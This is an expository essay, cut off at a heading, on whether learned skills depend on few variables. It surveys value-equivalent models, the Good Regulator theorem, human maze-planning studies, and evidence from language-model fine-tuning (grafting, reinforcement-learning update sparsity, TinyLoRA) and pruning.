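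If the driver later has to report planes as well, she needs a second value function, worth 1 when a plane is overhead and 0 otherwise. Its true expected value is 0.3, but a model without planes gives 0, so that model is no longer good enough. Grimm and colleagues work out how quickly such additions use up the freedom to be wrong. Take a world with known rewards, |S| states and |A| actions. The models that are value equivalent to the true one, for m independent policies and k independent value functions, form a set with at most

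|S| · ( |S||A| − mk )

dimensions, meaning numbers that can still vary freely. A world with 100 states and 4 actions starts with 39,600 of them. With four policies and ten value functions, up to 36,000 remain free, so a planner can get most of the model wrong without any loss. With four policies and a hundred value functions, none remains, and only the true model passes.

Grimm and colleagues also tested whether the freedom is useful. They let an agent act at random, then used its experience to fit two models of the same limited size. They fit one by maximum likelihood, the standard method, to predict every transition as well as possible, and the other only to match the value updates. They then planned with each model and scored the resulting policy in the real environment. In a grid of four rooms and in a game of catching a falling object, the value-equivalent models did better in every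 comparison, especially when the models were small. They also did better at balancing a pole on a cart, where both models were neural networks.

This supports the second premise for learners with limited capacity that are trained for a particular use. The general training of a large language model is closer to the other method. The model learns to predict the next word in all kinds of text, so it benefits from any knowledge that helps predict any of that text. Pressure to ignore planes could come only from later training on a narrower task, and a large network may have so much spare capacity that this pressure is weak.

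MuZero is the best-known system that Grimm and colleagues interpret in this way. This DeepMind program learned chess, Go, shogi and Atari video games without being told the rules. Its internal model predicts rewards, values and promising moves, but not what the next board or screen will look like. Grimm and colleagues suggest that MuZero outperforms similar systems because its training covers many policies and many functions at once. By their formula, such broad training should also bring its model closer to a complete one.

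### When one model has to serve many games

John Wentworth reached a similar conclusion by examining a theorem from Conant and Ashby (1970). Their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that the best and simplest regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a quantity under control, as a thermostat does with temperature. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth objects that their proof shows only that the regulator's output is a function of the system's state, so a device that merely copied its input to its output would count as a model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* adds that neither the original theorem nor Wentworth's first repair of it establishes anything about a regulator's internal structure.

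In Wentworth's stronger version of the Good Regulator theorem, which others have named the Gooder Regulator theorem, the regulator first sees some data X and stores a summary M. It then sees further data Y, from which it learns which game it has to play, and only then acts. It has to play every game optimally while storing as little as possible. The games must also be varied enough that if two values of X imply different probabilities for the state of the world, at least one game has a different best strategy for each.

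Under these conditions, M is equivalent to the full probability distribution over the state of the world, given X. This follows because if two values of X imply the same distribution, the same strategies are best for both, so a summary of minimal size will not distinguish them. If they imply different distributions, the best strategies differ in some game, so the summary has to distinguish them.

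Suppose a coin lies in one of eight boxes in a row. A player sees which box it is in, and later has to answer a question about its location. If the question is always whether the coin is in the left half, she needs to remember one bit. If we number the boxes in binary, from 000 to 111, and the question may be about any of the three digits, she needs to remember all three bits. Only the range of questions differs between the two cases.

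The theorem therefore supports sparse dependence for a system that plays only one game, and gives a reason for a general system to store everything. But once the general player hears the question, she needs only one of her three bits to answer it. The theorem constrains what a system must store before it knows the game, but not how much of that information it reads afterwards. It also assumes that the system plays optimally and is penalized for storing information, and a real network may not meet either condition. Some systems may not need a world model at all. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks "with apparently no model in sight".

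### Planning a route through a maze

People do seem to leave things out when they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, which appeared in Nature in 2022, asked participants to steer a dot through mazes on a screen. Each maze had a black cross in the middle and a new arrangement of blue obstacles, all in full view. Ho and colleagues suggest that a planner picks a subset c of the obstacles, plans the best route π_c as if the others did not exist, and then has to follow that route in the real maze. The best subset is the one with the highest value of

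U( π_c ) − |c|

where U falls by 1 for every step that the route takes in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the subset. An obstacle is therefore worth thinking about if ignoring it would cost more than one step. Seven obstacles have only 128 subsets, so Ho and colleagues could calculate the value of every one.

In the first experiment, 161 people completed twelve mazes with seven obstacles each and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ho and colleagues then sorted the 84 obstacles in two ways, by whether people should include them according to the theory and by whether people reported being aware of them. The association between the two sortings was 0.52, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match).

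People might remember an obstacle just because they passed it, so Ho and colleagues also used mazes with obstacles that were far from the best route but mattered a great deal for choosing it. Afterwards, 78 people saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. The theory predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. Two control groups took the same memory test without having planned anything. One had looked at the mazes for just as long while doing an unrelated task, and the other had followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's route. The theory still helped to explain the planners' answers after Ho and colleagues allowed for the control groups' answers. In another version, participants had to uncover obstacles with a computer mouse, and they more often uncovered the ones that were relevant according to the theory.

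These experiments are careful, but they support a narrower conclusion than the one about trained skills. Participants ignored some of seven obstacles on a screen, but the experiments didn't measure how much of their other knowledge they used. Most of the evidence also comes from what people could recall or report, and an obstacle that someone can't remember may still have affected her route.

The theory also leaves out how people find the right subset. To score a subset, Ho and colleagues ran the resulting plan through the full maze. A person who did the same would have to consider every obstacle to learn which ones to ignore, and so would save no effort. Ho and colleagues say explicitly that their calculation doesn't describe what goes on in people's heads.

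### Chess during an argument

The first premise is about a fixed task, and whether a task stays fixed depends on what else is happening. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis imagines an AI trained both to play chess and to argue with people. If the two activities never overlap, it can learn a separate model for each. But suppose it argues with someone while playing chess against him. The opponent's strategy may then reveal how he thinks, which helps in the argument. A heated argument may distract him from the board, so the AI could even start a quarrel to win the game. Winning or losing will affect his mood, and so which arguments will work on him.

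An opponent's mood can change which move is best. Suppose the AI can choose between a solid move, which wins 55 per cent of the time against anyone, and a trap, which wins 90 per cent of the time if the opponent misses it and 30 per cent if he sees it. A calm opponent misses the trap one time in five, so the trap wins 42 per cent of the time against him and the solid move is better. An angry opponent misses it three times in five, so the trap wins 66 per cent of the time and is the better choice.

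If the opponent is angry in half the games, an AI that knows his mood wins 60.5 per cent on average. An AI that ignores his mood does best by always playing the solid move, which wins 55 per cent. Mood is therefore relevant only if we care about a difference of 5.5 percentage points. An AI that always assumes the best reply depends on few variables, but it does worse against a real person than it could.

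In this example, the chess skill has to read only one extra variable if another part of the AI works out the probability that the opponent will miss the trap. Anger can have many causes, such as the subject of the argument, a bad night's sleep or an earlier defeat, but the choice of move needs only that probability. As with the variable for an opponent's fork, the count is much higher if it includes everything used to work out the probability.

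### How distance multiplies the variables

In *Convergence Towards World-Models*, Ruthenis gives a more general reason to expect many variables to be relevant. If an agent can set its target directly, it needs no other information. If the target is one link away in the causal graph, the agent's action and the target's other parents both affect it one step later, so the agent has to account for those parents. If the target is two links away, the parents of the parents matter too. The further away the target is, the more variables fall within this "causality cone".

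If every variable has three parents, then, leaving aside its own earlier values, a variable depends on up to 3 others one step back, 9 two steps back and 243 five steps back. At thirteen steps the limit is about 1.6 million, which is more than the total number of variables in a million-variable model.

These are upper limits because they assume that no two variables share a parent, but in physical space neighbouring variables share most of their parents. On a large grid where each square depends on itself and the four squares next to it, at most 61 squares matter after five steps and 365 after thirteen. In chess, if we treat the opponent's replies as given, the number can't exceed the 70 or so variables of the position, no matter how deep the search goes.

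How much each variable matters depends on how the values combine. Suppose every variable is the average of its three parents. Five steps back, a variable has 243 ancestors, and each accounts for only 0.4 per cent of its value. If the ancestors vary independently, their variations largely cancel, and the result varies only about 6 per cent as much as a single ancestor does. A planner could replace all 243 with their usual average and make only small errors. Suppose instead that every variable records whether an odd number of its three parents is switched on. Changing any one of the 243 ancestors then reverses the result. If each is equally likely to be on or off, a planner who knows 242 of them still has only a 50 per cent chance of predicting the result.

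Ruthenis accepts that influences may cancel in this way. In an environment that "abstracts well", a simpler, higher-level model can be enough, though he still expects more distant targets to generally require more variables. The first premise is therefore safest for nearby targets, closed systems and quantities that behave like averages, and weakest where small causes can change a distant outcome, as when one remark in an argument makes the opponent walk out.

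### Fodor on what can bear on what

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and the understanding of speech rely on modules that are encapsulated, meaning that each works from its own restricted store of information and cannot use the rest of what the person knows. Visual illusions are the standard evidence. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with differently angled fins at their ends look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them.

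According to Fodor, the central thinking by which people form beliefs and make plans can draw on anything they know. Any fact may bear on any question, so a discovery in botany could in principle help settle a dispute in astronomy. How well a belief is supported can also depend on the person's beliefs as a whole, for example on which theory makes the whole set simpler. Ruthenis similarly expects an agent's planner to need access to its entire world model, since the agent often can't tell in advance which facts will matter for a goal.

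The grandmaster's skill could be sparse in either of two ways. If it is encapsulated, her knowledge that the opponent panics under time pressure can't influence her move, even when it would win the game. If she merely has a habit of looking only at the board, she usually ignores that knowledge but uses it when it matters. Ordinary games won't reveal the difference, because in most of them nothing outside the board is relevant. To test for it, we have to make some outside fact relevant and see whether her play changes. Players who choose sharp lines against nervous opponents are using such a fact, so their choice among good moves is not encapsulated, though their ability to see a fork at a glance might still be.

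### A few variables at a time

A mind might draw on anything it knows over the course of an hour and still use very little at any given moment. In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) proposes building AI systems that work like this. The system has a very large internal state h, which represents all the information currently available to it. A mechanism of attention picks a few elements of h and combines them into a much smaller state c, which corresponds to a single thought:

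c(t) = C( h(t), c(t−1), z(t) )

Here C is the attention mechanism, c(t−1) is the previous thought, and z is random noise that lets the system explore different thoughts. Bengio compares a thought to a sentence, which can say something true and useful about the world with only a handful of concepts. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) describes a version of this idea using a graph in which each piece of knowledge links only a few variables, so each step of reasoning has to deal with only a few, however many the graph contains.

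If this is right, sparse dependence can take two forms. With fixed sparsity, a skill reads the same few variables on every input. With momentary sparsity, it reads only a few variables on each input but may read all of them over many inputs. For example, a skill might receive a number k between 1 and 1,000 and return the value of the variable x_k. Its output depends on two variables on each input, k and x_k, but on 1,001 over all inputs.

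Ablation can easily mislead someone studying this skill. If all values of k are equally common, replacing x₇ with a false value has no effect on 999 inputs out of 1,000, so x₇ looks useless, as does each of the other 999 variables. Yet if we keep only k and ten of those variables, the skill works on just 1 per cent of inputs. No small set of variables is enough for a skill with momentary sparsity.

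In this example, k is given in the input. A real mind usually has to work out which variables matter now, which raises Fodor's problem again. In Bengio's formula, the attention mechanism C takes the whole of h as its input, so although each thought involves only a few variables, a change anywhere in h could change which thought comes next. Bengio leaves open how to train C to make that choice. If the system were rewarded only for accurate prediction, it would learn to attend to things that are trivially easy to predict. His paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

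### Finding the right few

Choosing which variables to represent is sometimes easy. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that never has to consider the whole scene. In a maze, it starts by representing only the dot, the goal and the central cross, and plans a route as if there were no other obstacles. It then simulates following the route, checking each next step against the maze on the screen. If an obstacle is in the way, the planner adds it to its representation and replans. It gradually drops obstacles that it has not needed for a while.

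When Chen, Cheyette and colleagues reanalysed the data from Ho's nine planning experiments, this model and Ho's theory fit the results of a memory test about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. In the two experiments where people had to uncover obstacles with the mouse, this model did clearly better (0.88 against 0.65, and 0.95 against 0.74). It also represented fewer obstacles on average, because it leaves out obstacles on routes it doesn't try.

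They then ran an experiment to separate the two accounts. Participants predicted which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles. The ball would hit some obstacles that didn't affect which bucket it landed in. Others made a large difference, but the ball had only a 50% chance of hitting them. Ho's theory predicts better memory for the obstacles that affect the result, while the just-in-time model predicts better memory for the ones the ball hits. Participants' memory correlated positively with the just-in-time model's predictions (0.84) and negatively with those of Ho's theory (−0.65).

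This result weakens the inference from the variables a task makes relevant to the variables a skill uses. People kept track of obstacles that made no difference to the answer, and had poorer memories of some that did. They used few variables, but not the few that the task made relevant. Someone who worked out which variables the best answer depends on would therefore have been wrong about which ones these people kept in mind. A trained network could also use different variables from the ones its task makes relevant.

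The just-in-time method depends on favourable conditions. Obstacles affected the ball or the dot only when they were close to it, so the planner always knew where to look next. The scene stayed in view, so the planner could look things up instead of remembering them. Only one object moved, and only a handful of obstacles mattered. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also suggest that people in familiar places combine this kind of search with what they have learned to look for. For example, someone crossing her home town might think of a few useful landmarks before setting out. A well-practised skill may resemble this case more than a first look at a maze.

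*Visual scoping operations for physical assembly* (2021) found a similar advantage in simulated planners that had to rebuild a tower of blocks. A planner that considered one part of the tower at a time did about as well as one that first worked out the best way to divide the whole job, with much less computation. Here too, the planners could use position to decide what to consider next, and the blocks behaved predictably.

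Momentary sparsity therefore helps some skills more than others. Chess against an opponent who always finds the best reply doesn't need it, since the same 70 or so variables are enough for every move. Multiplying two numbers and checking subject-verb agreement don't need it either. Finding a route or building a tower involves different objects at different moments, but the objects all belong to one scene and their positions show which to consider next, so the skill uses a limited set of variables overall.

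Arguing, negotiating or diagnosing an illness may involve only a few variables at a time, but the next relevant one can come from any subject, and nothing as simple as position shows where to look for it. A system with such a skill has to keep most of its world model available and have some way of searching it. Some skills, such as programming, combine both kinds of work. Correcting the indentation of a Python file requires only the file, but writing a program to calculate hospital bills may require facts about surgery, tax law and leap years, a few at a time.

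## How few parameters fine-tuning has to change

To get a language model to do one job well, such as sorting film reviews or solving school maths problems, people usually fine-tune a general model. They can then compare its parameters before and after to work out which changes the new skill needed. Sometimes it needs very few. In one recent experiment, training just thirteen parameters raised a model's score on a set of maths problems from 76 to 91 per cent. A change this small can still make use of a very large model, so it doesn't show that the skill itself is tiny.

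### Grafting a skill onto the original model

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, set out to find which parameters of a fine-tuned model hold the skill it has just learned. They call this skill localisation. Their method, grafting, needs the model's parameters before fine-tuning, θ_pre, and after it, θ_ft. A mask γ gives the value 1 to each parameter in a chosen region and 0 to all the others. The grafted model then has the parameters

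θ_graft = γ · θ_ft + (1 − γ) · θ_pre

where the multiplication is done separately for each parameter. Suppose fine-tuning moves three parameters from (0.20, −0.50, 0.10) to (0.26, −0.49, 0.13). With the mask (1, 0, 0), the grafted model has (0.26, −0.50, 0.10). If a mask with very few ones gives a model that performs about as well as the fine-tuned one, the changes in that region are sufficient for the skill.

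The obvious region to try is the set of parameters that moved furthest, but small regions chosen this way perform badly. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore train the mask itself. Training works by small adjustments and can't flip an entry straight from 0 to 1, so they give each parameter an adjustable number S and pass it through the sigmoid function σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

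γ = γ_base · (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ_base) · σ(S)

Here γ_base marks the 0.001 per cent of parameters that changed most during fine-tuning. At the start σ(S) is close to 0 everywhere, so γ is almost equal to γ_base. Raising σ(S) towards 1 for a parameter removes it from the region if γ_base included it and adds it otherwise. A hundred training steps adjust S to reduce the grafted model's errors, while θ_pre and θ_ft stay fixed.

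The experiments used RoBERTa-base on 13 tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The regions contained at most 0.01 per cent of the parameters, or fewer than 8,500. With the larger of two training sets, the grafted models kept at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned accuracy on all 12 tasks with results. On one set of film reviews, the grafted model scored 92.4 per cent, compared with 92.3 per cent for the fine-tuned model. With the smaller training set, the grafted models kept only 93 or 94 per cent of the fine-tuned accuracy on three of the 13 tasks.

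The 95 per cent figure slightly overstates how much the graft kept, because it counts answers that a model would get right by guessing. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, accuracy fell from 88.0 to 84.7 per cent, so the graft kept 96 per cent of it. But guessing would score about 50 per cent, and the graft kept 34.7 of the 38 points above that, or 91 per cent.

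Most of the other changes seem to have done little for the skill, and some did harm. The fine-tuned QNLI model was overconfident, with an average gap of 10.2 points between its confidence and its accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the grafted model. The grafted model also did about 5 points better on two related tasks it had not been trained on. Fine-tuning had apparently adjusted many parameters to fit quirks of the training examples.

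Panigrahi and colleagues also trained another copy of RoBERTa on eight tasks at once and looked for a region for each. The regions barely overlapped, though similar tasks shared slightly more parameters. Grafting one region mostly helped its own task and a few similar ones. Sometimes the benefit went only one way, as with two paraphrasing tasks where the first task's region helped with the second but not the reverse. When the researchers grafted the regions for a group of tasks together, the model kept around 70 per cent of the accuracy gains on those tasks.

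### What the rest of the model contributes

In a grafted model, the parameters outside the region keep their original values. When Panigrahi and colleagues set them to zero instead, without retraining, the models failed completely, even when the region held 90 per cent of all parameters. So although changing 8,500 parameters was enough to add a skill to RoBERTa, the model needed far more than those to perform it.

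A toy model shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model has 100 million parameters, and all but one of them compute a score F(x) for how positive a review x is. The last parameter, w, multiplies this score, and the model outputs "positive" whenever w·F(x) is above zero. If w starts at −1, the model gets nearly every review wrong. Fine-tuning changes w to 1. Grafting that one parameter onto the original model recovers the whole skill, but setting the others to zero destroys it, because F(x) is then zero for every review.

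Grafting therefore measures what fine-tuning added to a model, not how much of the model the skill uses. The near-disjoint regions also aren't evidence that the skills are separate, because eight tasks could each have their own w and still share the computation of F(x).

The zeroing test doesn't measure how much of the model the skill needs, because the zeros themselves may cause much of the damage, as they did in GPT-2. Even a region with 90 per cent of RoBERTa's parameters leaves out millions of them. Research on "lottery tickets" has shown that smaller subnetworks can work if they are retrained.

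Wang and colleagues' 2022 research on skill neurons gives a less extreme estimate for the same model. They kept only the top skill neurons active and reduced RoBERTa to 66.6 per cent of its original parameters, which made it about 1.4 times as fast. That is thousands of times as many parameters as a graft changes. They also found that the skill neurons for two sets of film reviews mattered more for judging the sentiment of tweets than those for unrelated tasks did. So the neurons are partly specific to a kind of task, though they depend on most of the network around them.

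Panigrahi and colleagues criticise the skill-neuron approach because a neuron's activation depends on the input and on many other parameters. They wanted to locate a skill in particular parameters instead. But grafted parameters have the same problem, because the test with zeros shows that their effect also depends on the rest of the network.

### Why the optimiser matters

The small regions in RoBERTa also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes. For each parameter, training calculates a gradient g, which measures how much a small change in that parameter would affect the error. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, uses it directly:

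new θ = θ − η · g

where η is the learning rate. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, divides by the typical size of the parameter's recent gradients. If one parameter has a steady gradient of 0.1 and another of 0.0001, SGD moves the first a thousand times as far as the second. AdamW moves both by about η at each step.

Panigrahi and colleagues found their sparse grafts in models fine-tuned with SGD. When they fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, no small region performed well. Sparse grafts reappeared when they added a penalty on the total distance the parameters moved. The two optimisers gave similar accuracy, so the size of the region depended on how the model had learned the skill as well as on the skill itself. But AdamW produced separate regions without a penalty when the model learned eight tasks together. Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that having to do well on several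 tasks at once makes a model more likely to use separate regions for them.

Which parameters have to change also depends on the method of fine-tuning. BitFit trains only a network's biases (the constants that neurons add to their totals), which are about 0.1 per cent of RoBERTa's parameters, and it reached 87.8 per cent on QNLI. Yet grafting only the biases from an ordinary fine-tuned model didn't work. Fine-tuning can thus reach nearly the same accuracy by changing different parameters, so no single set of changes can be called the location of the skill.

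### Reinforcement learning and rounding

RoBERTa learned its tasks through supervised fine-tuning, which means training on examples paired with the right answers. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to improve language models, especially in maths and programming. In the most common version, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

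*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Across ten models and seven algorithms, reinforcement learning changed only about 5 to 30 per cent of the parameters. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for more than 8,000 steps, 14 per cent changed appreciably. Supervised fine-tuning usually changed 85 to 94 per cent.

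Nearly every weight matrix (the table of weights that connects one set of neurons to the next) had a similar share of the changes. Mukherjee and colleagues then froze the parameters that had not changed and repeated the training. One of the two models they tested this way scored 72.2 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 69.8 per cent after the first run. But they knew which parameters to freeze only because they had already trained the whole model once. They also point out that a sparse change to a dense model leaves it dense, as the RoBERTa experiment with zeros showed.

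Later research has cast doubt on what these percentages mean. Most language models store parameters in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A change smaller than about 1/256 of a parameter's value is lost in rounding. For a parameter of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, 0.000003, it takes about 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored value.

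Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured weight updates in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99 per cent of the parameters had a nonzero gradient, which means training was adjusting them, but about 99 per cent kept the same value after rounding. Training usually keeps a more precise copy of the parameters in which small changes accumulate, and over a whole run far more than 1 per cent of them can change.

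Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the changes in *The Path Not Taken*, using a method that allows for rounding. The 2025 survey had treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which is large relative to a very small parameter but negligible relative to a large one. In the recount, reinforcement learning left between 36 and 92 per cent of parameters unchanged, depending on the model. This sparsity largely disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more changes survived rounding. They also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that it mostly disappears when the parameters are stored with more digits, although the model gets no better at its task. If a model can learn the same skill with either sparse or dense changes, the sparsity is not a property of the skill.

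The visible changes are not randomly located, though. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed parameters had an overlap of about 0.58 (where 1 means identical), against about 0.43 expected by chance. The pattern depended on how the original model's parameters were arranged. When the researchers rotated the parameters in a way that left the model's outputs the same, the extra overlap vanished. The rotation didn't change the model's knowledge or the skills it had to learn, so the overlap can't mark where reasoning is stored.

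*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that separate runs of reinforcement learning take different shortcuts instead of converging on shared directions. Two runs can still change many of the same parameters, because they may move those parameters in different directions.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) saw the same contrast between SGD and AdamW in *Do We Need Adam?*, where they trained Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters, on maths problems with each optimiser. AdamW changed 8.7 per cent of the parameters, several hundred times the share that SGD changed, which was about 0.01 per cent. The two models were about equally good, with the AdamW model averaging 69.5 per cent on six benchmarks and the SGD model 70.0 per cent when they could write long answers. Even SGD changed roughly 800,000 parameters, far more than a RoBERTa graft contains.

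### Thirteen trained numbers

It is also possible to limit in advance how much fine-tuning can adjust. The standard method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction to add to it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, even the smallest version of LoRA trains about 3 million numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a version called TinyLoRA that can train as few as one. It replaces W with

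W′ = W + UΣ( v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ )Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and describe the two directions in which W acts most strongly. Each P is a small random matrix that never changes. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and many weight matrices across the network can share them.

Changing any one of TinyLoRA's thirteen trained parameters alters almost every entry in every matrix connected to it, so training them may change billions of the model's weights. A RoBERTa graft changes fewer than 8,500. By the measure used in the studies of sparse updates, TinyLoRA would count as one of the densest methods.

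Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 7.6 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Training just 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, raised its accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, and training 120 raised it to 95 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83 and 84 per cent respectively.

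They also trained the model on harder problems and tested it on six benchmarks. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the average improvement from training the whole model, and training 196 gave 87 per cent. But the same model starts at 88.2 per cent on GSM8K in this table, not 76, so the gain from 13 parameters is 3.6 points instead of 15. Morris and colleagues took the table's first and last rows from another group's paper. A model's starting score can depend heavily on how the question is put and how the answer is marked, so part of the 15-point gain may come from learning to meet those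 requirements.

An independent test this month found large gains in some models and hardly any in others. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tried TinyLoRA on ten models from four families. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no training to follow instructions, training four parameters raised the MATH-500 score by 6.9 points and training 256 raised it by 16.9. LoRA with 81 million parameters raised it by 28.5. On Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, training up to four parameters changed the score by at most 1.9 points.

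Morris and colleagues also found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. They mention the suspicion that Qwen's original training included similar problems. If so, some of the improvement could come from recalling familiar material.

These experiments are part of research on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of adjustable quantities with which training can still reach a chosen share of full performance. If it is small, good solutions fill so much of the space around the original model that a search in a few directions will find one. On GSM8K, Morris and colleagues got 95 per cent of the full gain with 120 numbers. In the tests by Kulkarni and colleagues, 256 numbers gave only 59 per cent of LoRA's gain on MATH-500. Like the fraction of a model that a skill uses, the intrinsic dimension depends on the model, the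 task and the chosen share of performance. It also tends to be lower for larger models, which Morris and colleagues found needed fewer trained numbers to come within 5 per cent of their best performance. A larger model doesn't necessarily use less of itself to solve a problem, so the intrinsic dimension can't measure how much knowledge the skill uses.

### Selecting a skill or redirecting a computation

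Such small changes could have such large effects in two ways. The model may already have had the skill, so that fine-tuning only had to select it. Or fine-tuning may have redirected a large computation that the model also uses for other things, giving it a skill it did not have before.

Either way, the knowledge can't have come from the thirteen numbers. At 16 bits each, they hold 208 bits, about a third of what it takes to record a chess game of forty moves a side. That is too little space for the rules of arithmetic, let alone the meaning of word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already stored what it needed and had to change only its style, perhaps by learning to write longer answers.

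Reinforcement learning with checkable answers also favours selection by its design. In GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these results, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer gets a score:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one answer in four is right, the right answer scores about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6 each, so training makes the right one more likely. If all four are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them. The model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably. It may still gain new abilities, since getting better at easy problems may bring harder ones within reach, but each step starts from something it can already do.

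In 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers, and about 9 per cent of its parameters changed, even though the training was supervised. Supervised fine-tuning changed about 93 per cent of a Llama model's parameters when the training text was unlike the model's own output. Rounding may account for some of the difference, but it makes sense that a model needs less adjustment to repeat something it already tends to write.

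The strongest evidence for selection may be how little searching it takes to improve a model. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced GRPO with a method that tries different parameter values, counts the correct answers and uses the counts to choose the next values. Training a single parameter this way raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by 5.8 points. Random matrices, not designed for maths, determined how that parameter changed the model. If moving a model in an almost arbitrary direction makes it noticeably better at maths, it was probably close to solving those problems already.

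The case is weaker outside the Qwen family. Llama reaches about the same level as Qwen on GSM8K when all its parameters are trained, but it barely improves with fewer than five trained parameters. Llama may have the same skill in a form that so few parameters can't bring out, or it may have to learn more. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, training four parameters gave at most 36 per cent of the gain from LoRA, and the experiments don't show whether the rest comes from new knowledge or from finer control of existing knowledge. Nearly all the results with very few trained parameters also come from maths, where a model can do better by writing out its working, without learning anything new.

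Longer answers can't be the whole explanation either. Kulkarni and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B still gained 28.5 points with LoRA. The instruction-trained version gained only 2.9. In the other group's results that Morris and colleagues reprinted, training all the parameters raised the same instruction-trained model's score by 13.6 points. The token limit may explain part of the difference, by keeping the model from writing more, but Kulkarni and colleagues also used LoRA instead of training every parameter. A fairer test would have the original model write longer answers and measure how much of the gain appears without training.

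On the evidence so far, selection is the better explanation for Qwen's gains in maths. It explains where the skill came from, but a skill that existed before fine-tuning can still share its computation with many others. In the toy model, the ability to judge reviews was present before fine-tuning changed w, and it used all 100 million parameters. TinyLoRA fits this picture because its few trained parameters act on matrices throughout the network, while the original weights stay in place and still perform most of the computation. To find out how many of those weights a maths problem needs, someone would have to remove some and test whether the model can still solve it.

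## Pruning a general model down to one skill

Pruning removes parts of a trained network. Engineers mostly use it to make models cheaper to run, so they try to keep all of a model's abilities, while task-specific pruning tries to keep only one. If a model can lose half its neurons and still write Python, the remaining half is enough for Python. It is harder to establish whether the model relied on only that half before pruning, especially if the researchers retrain it afterward.

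### Score, remove, retrain

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, describe a simple version of the procedure. They divide the network into components, such as single neurons with their incoming and outgoing weights, and give each component g a score:

s(g) = | average loss without g − average loss with g |

The loss measures how badly the model predicts examples of the chosen task. Researchers remove the components with the lowest scores until the model is as small as they want, then train what is left on the task for a while. A complete test would then measure the model's other skills as well as the one they wanted to keep.

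The score doesn't show whether a component helps or harms. If the loss is 1.30, a neuron scores 0.10 whether removing it raises the loss to 1.40 or lowers it to 1.20. The procedure also tests components one at a time, so in the earlier toy model it would give both copies of x1 a score of zero and remove both.

Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, has about 131,000 neurons, and testing each one on many documents would be slow. Michaud and colleagues therefore estimate the scores from gradients. Removing a component changes each of its parameters θᵢ by −θᵢ, so the estimated effect on the loss is

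attribution(g) = | sum over the parameters in g of gradientᵢ × (−θᵢ) |

A single set of gradients is enough to estimate the scores of all components. For neurons in Llama, the estimates correlated fairly well with the true scores (0.80, on a logarithmic scale). The correlation was only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, so the estimates were almost useless there.

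Researchers were pruning small networks in the 1980s. In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which also made pruning a way to study learning. They trained image classifiers, removed the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and trained again. Some of these subnetworks, the "winning tickets", had less than a fifth of the original weights and were about as accurate as the full network. This shows that a much smaller network could have learned the task, but the full network may still have used its other weights.

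### Looking for Python neurons

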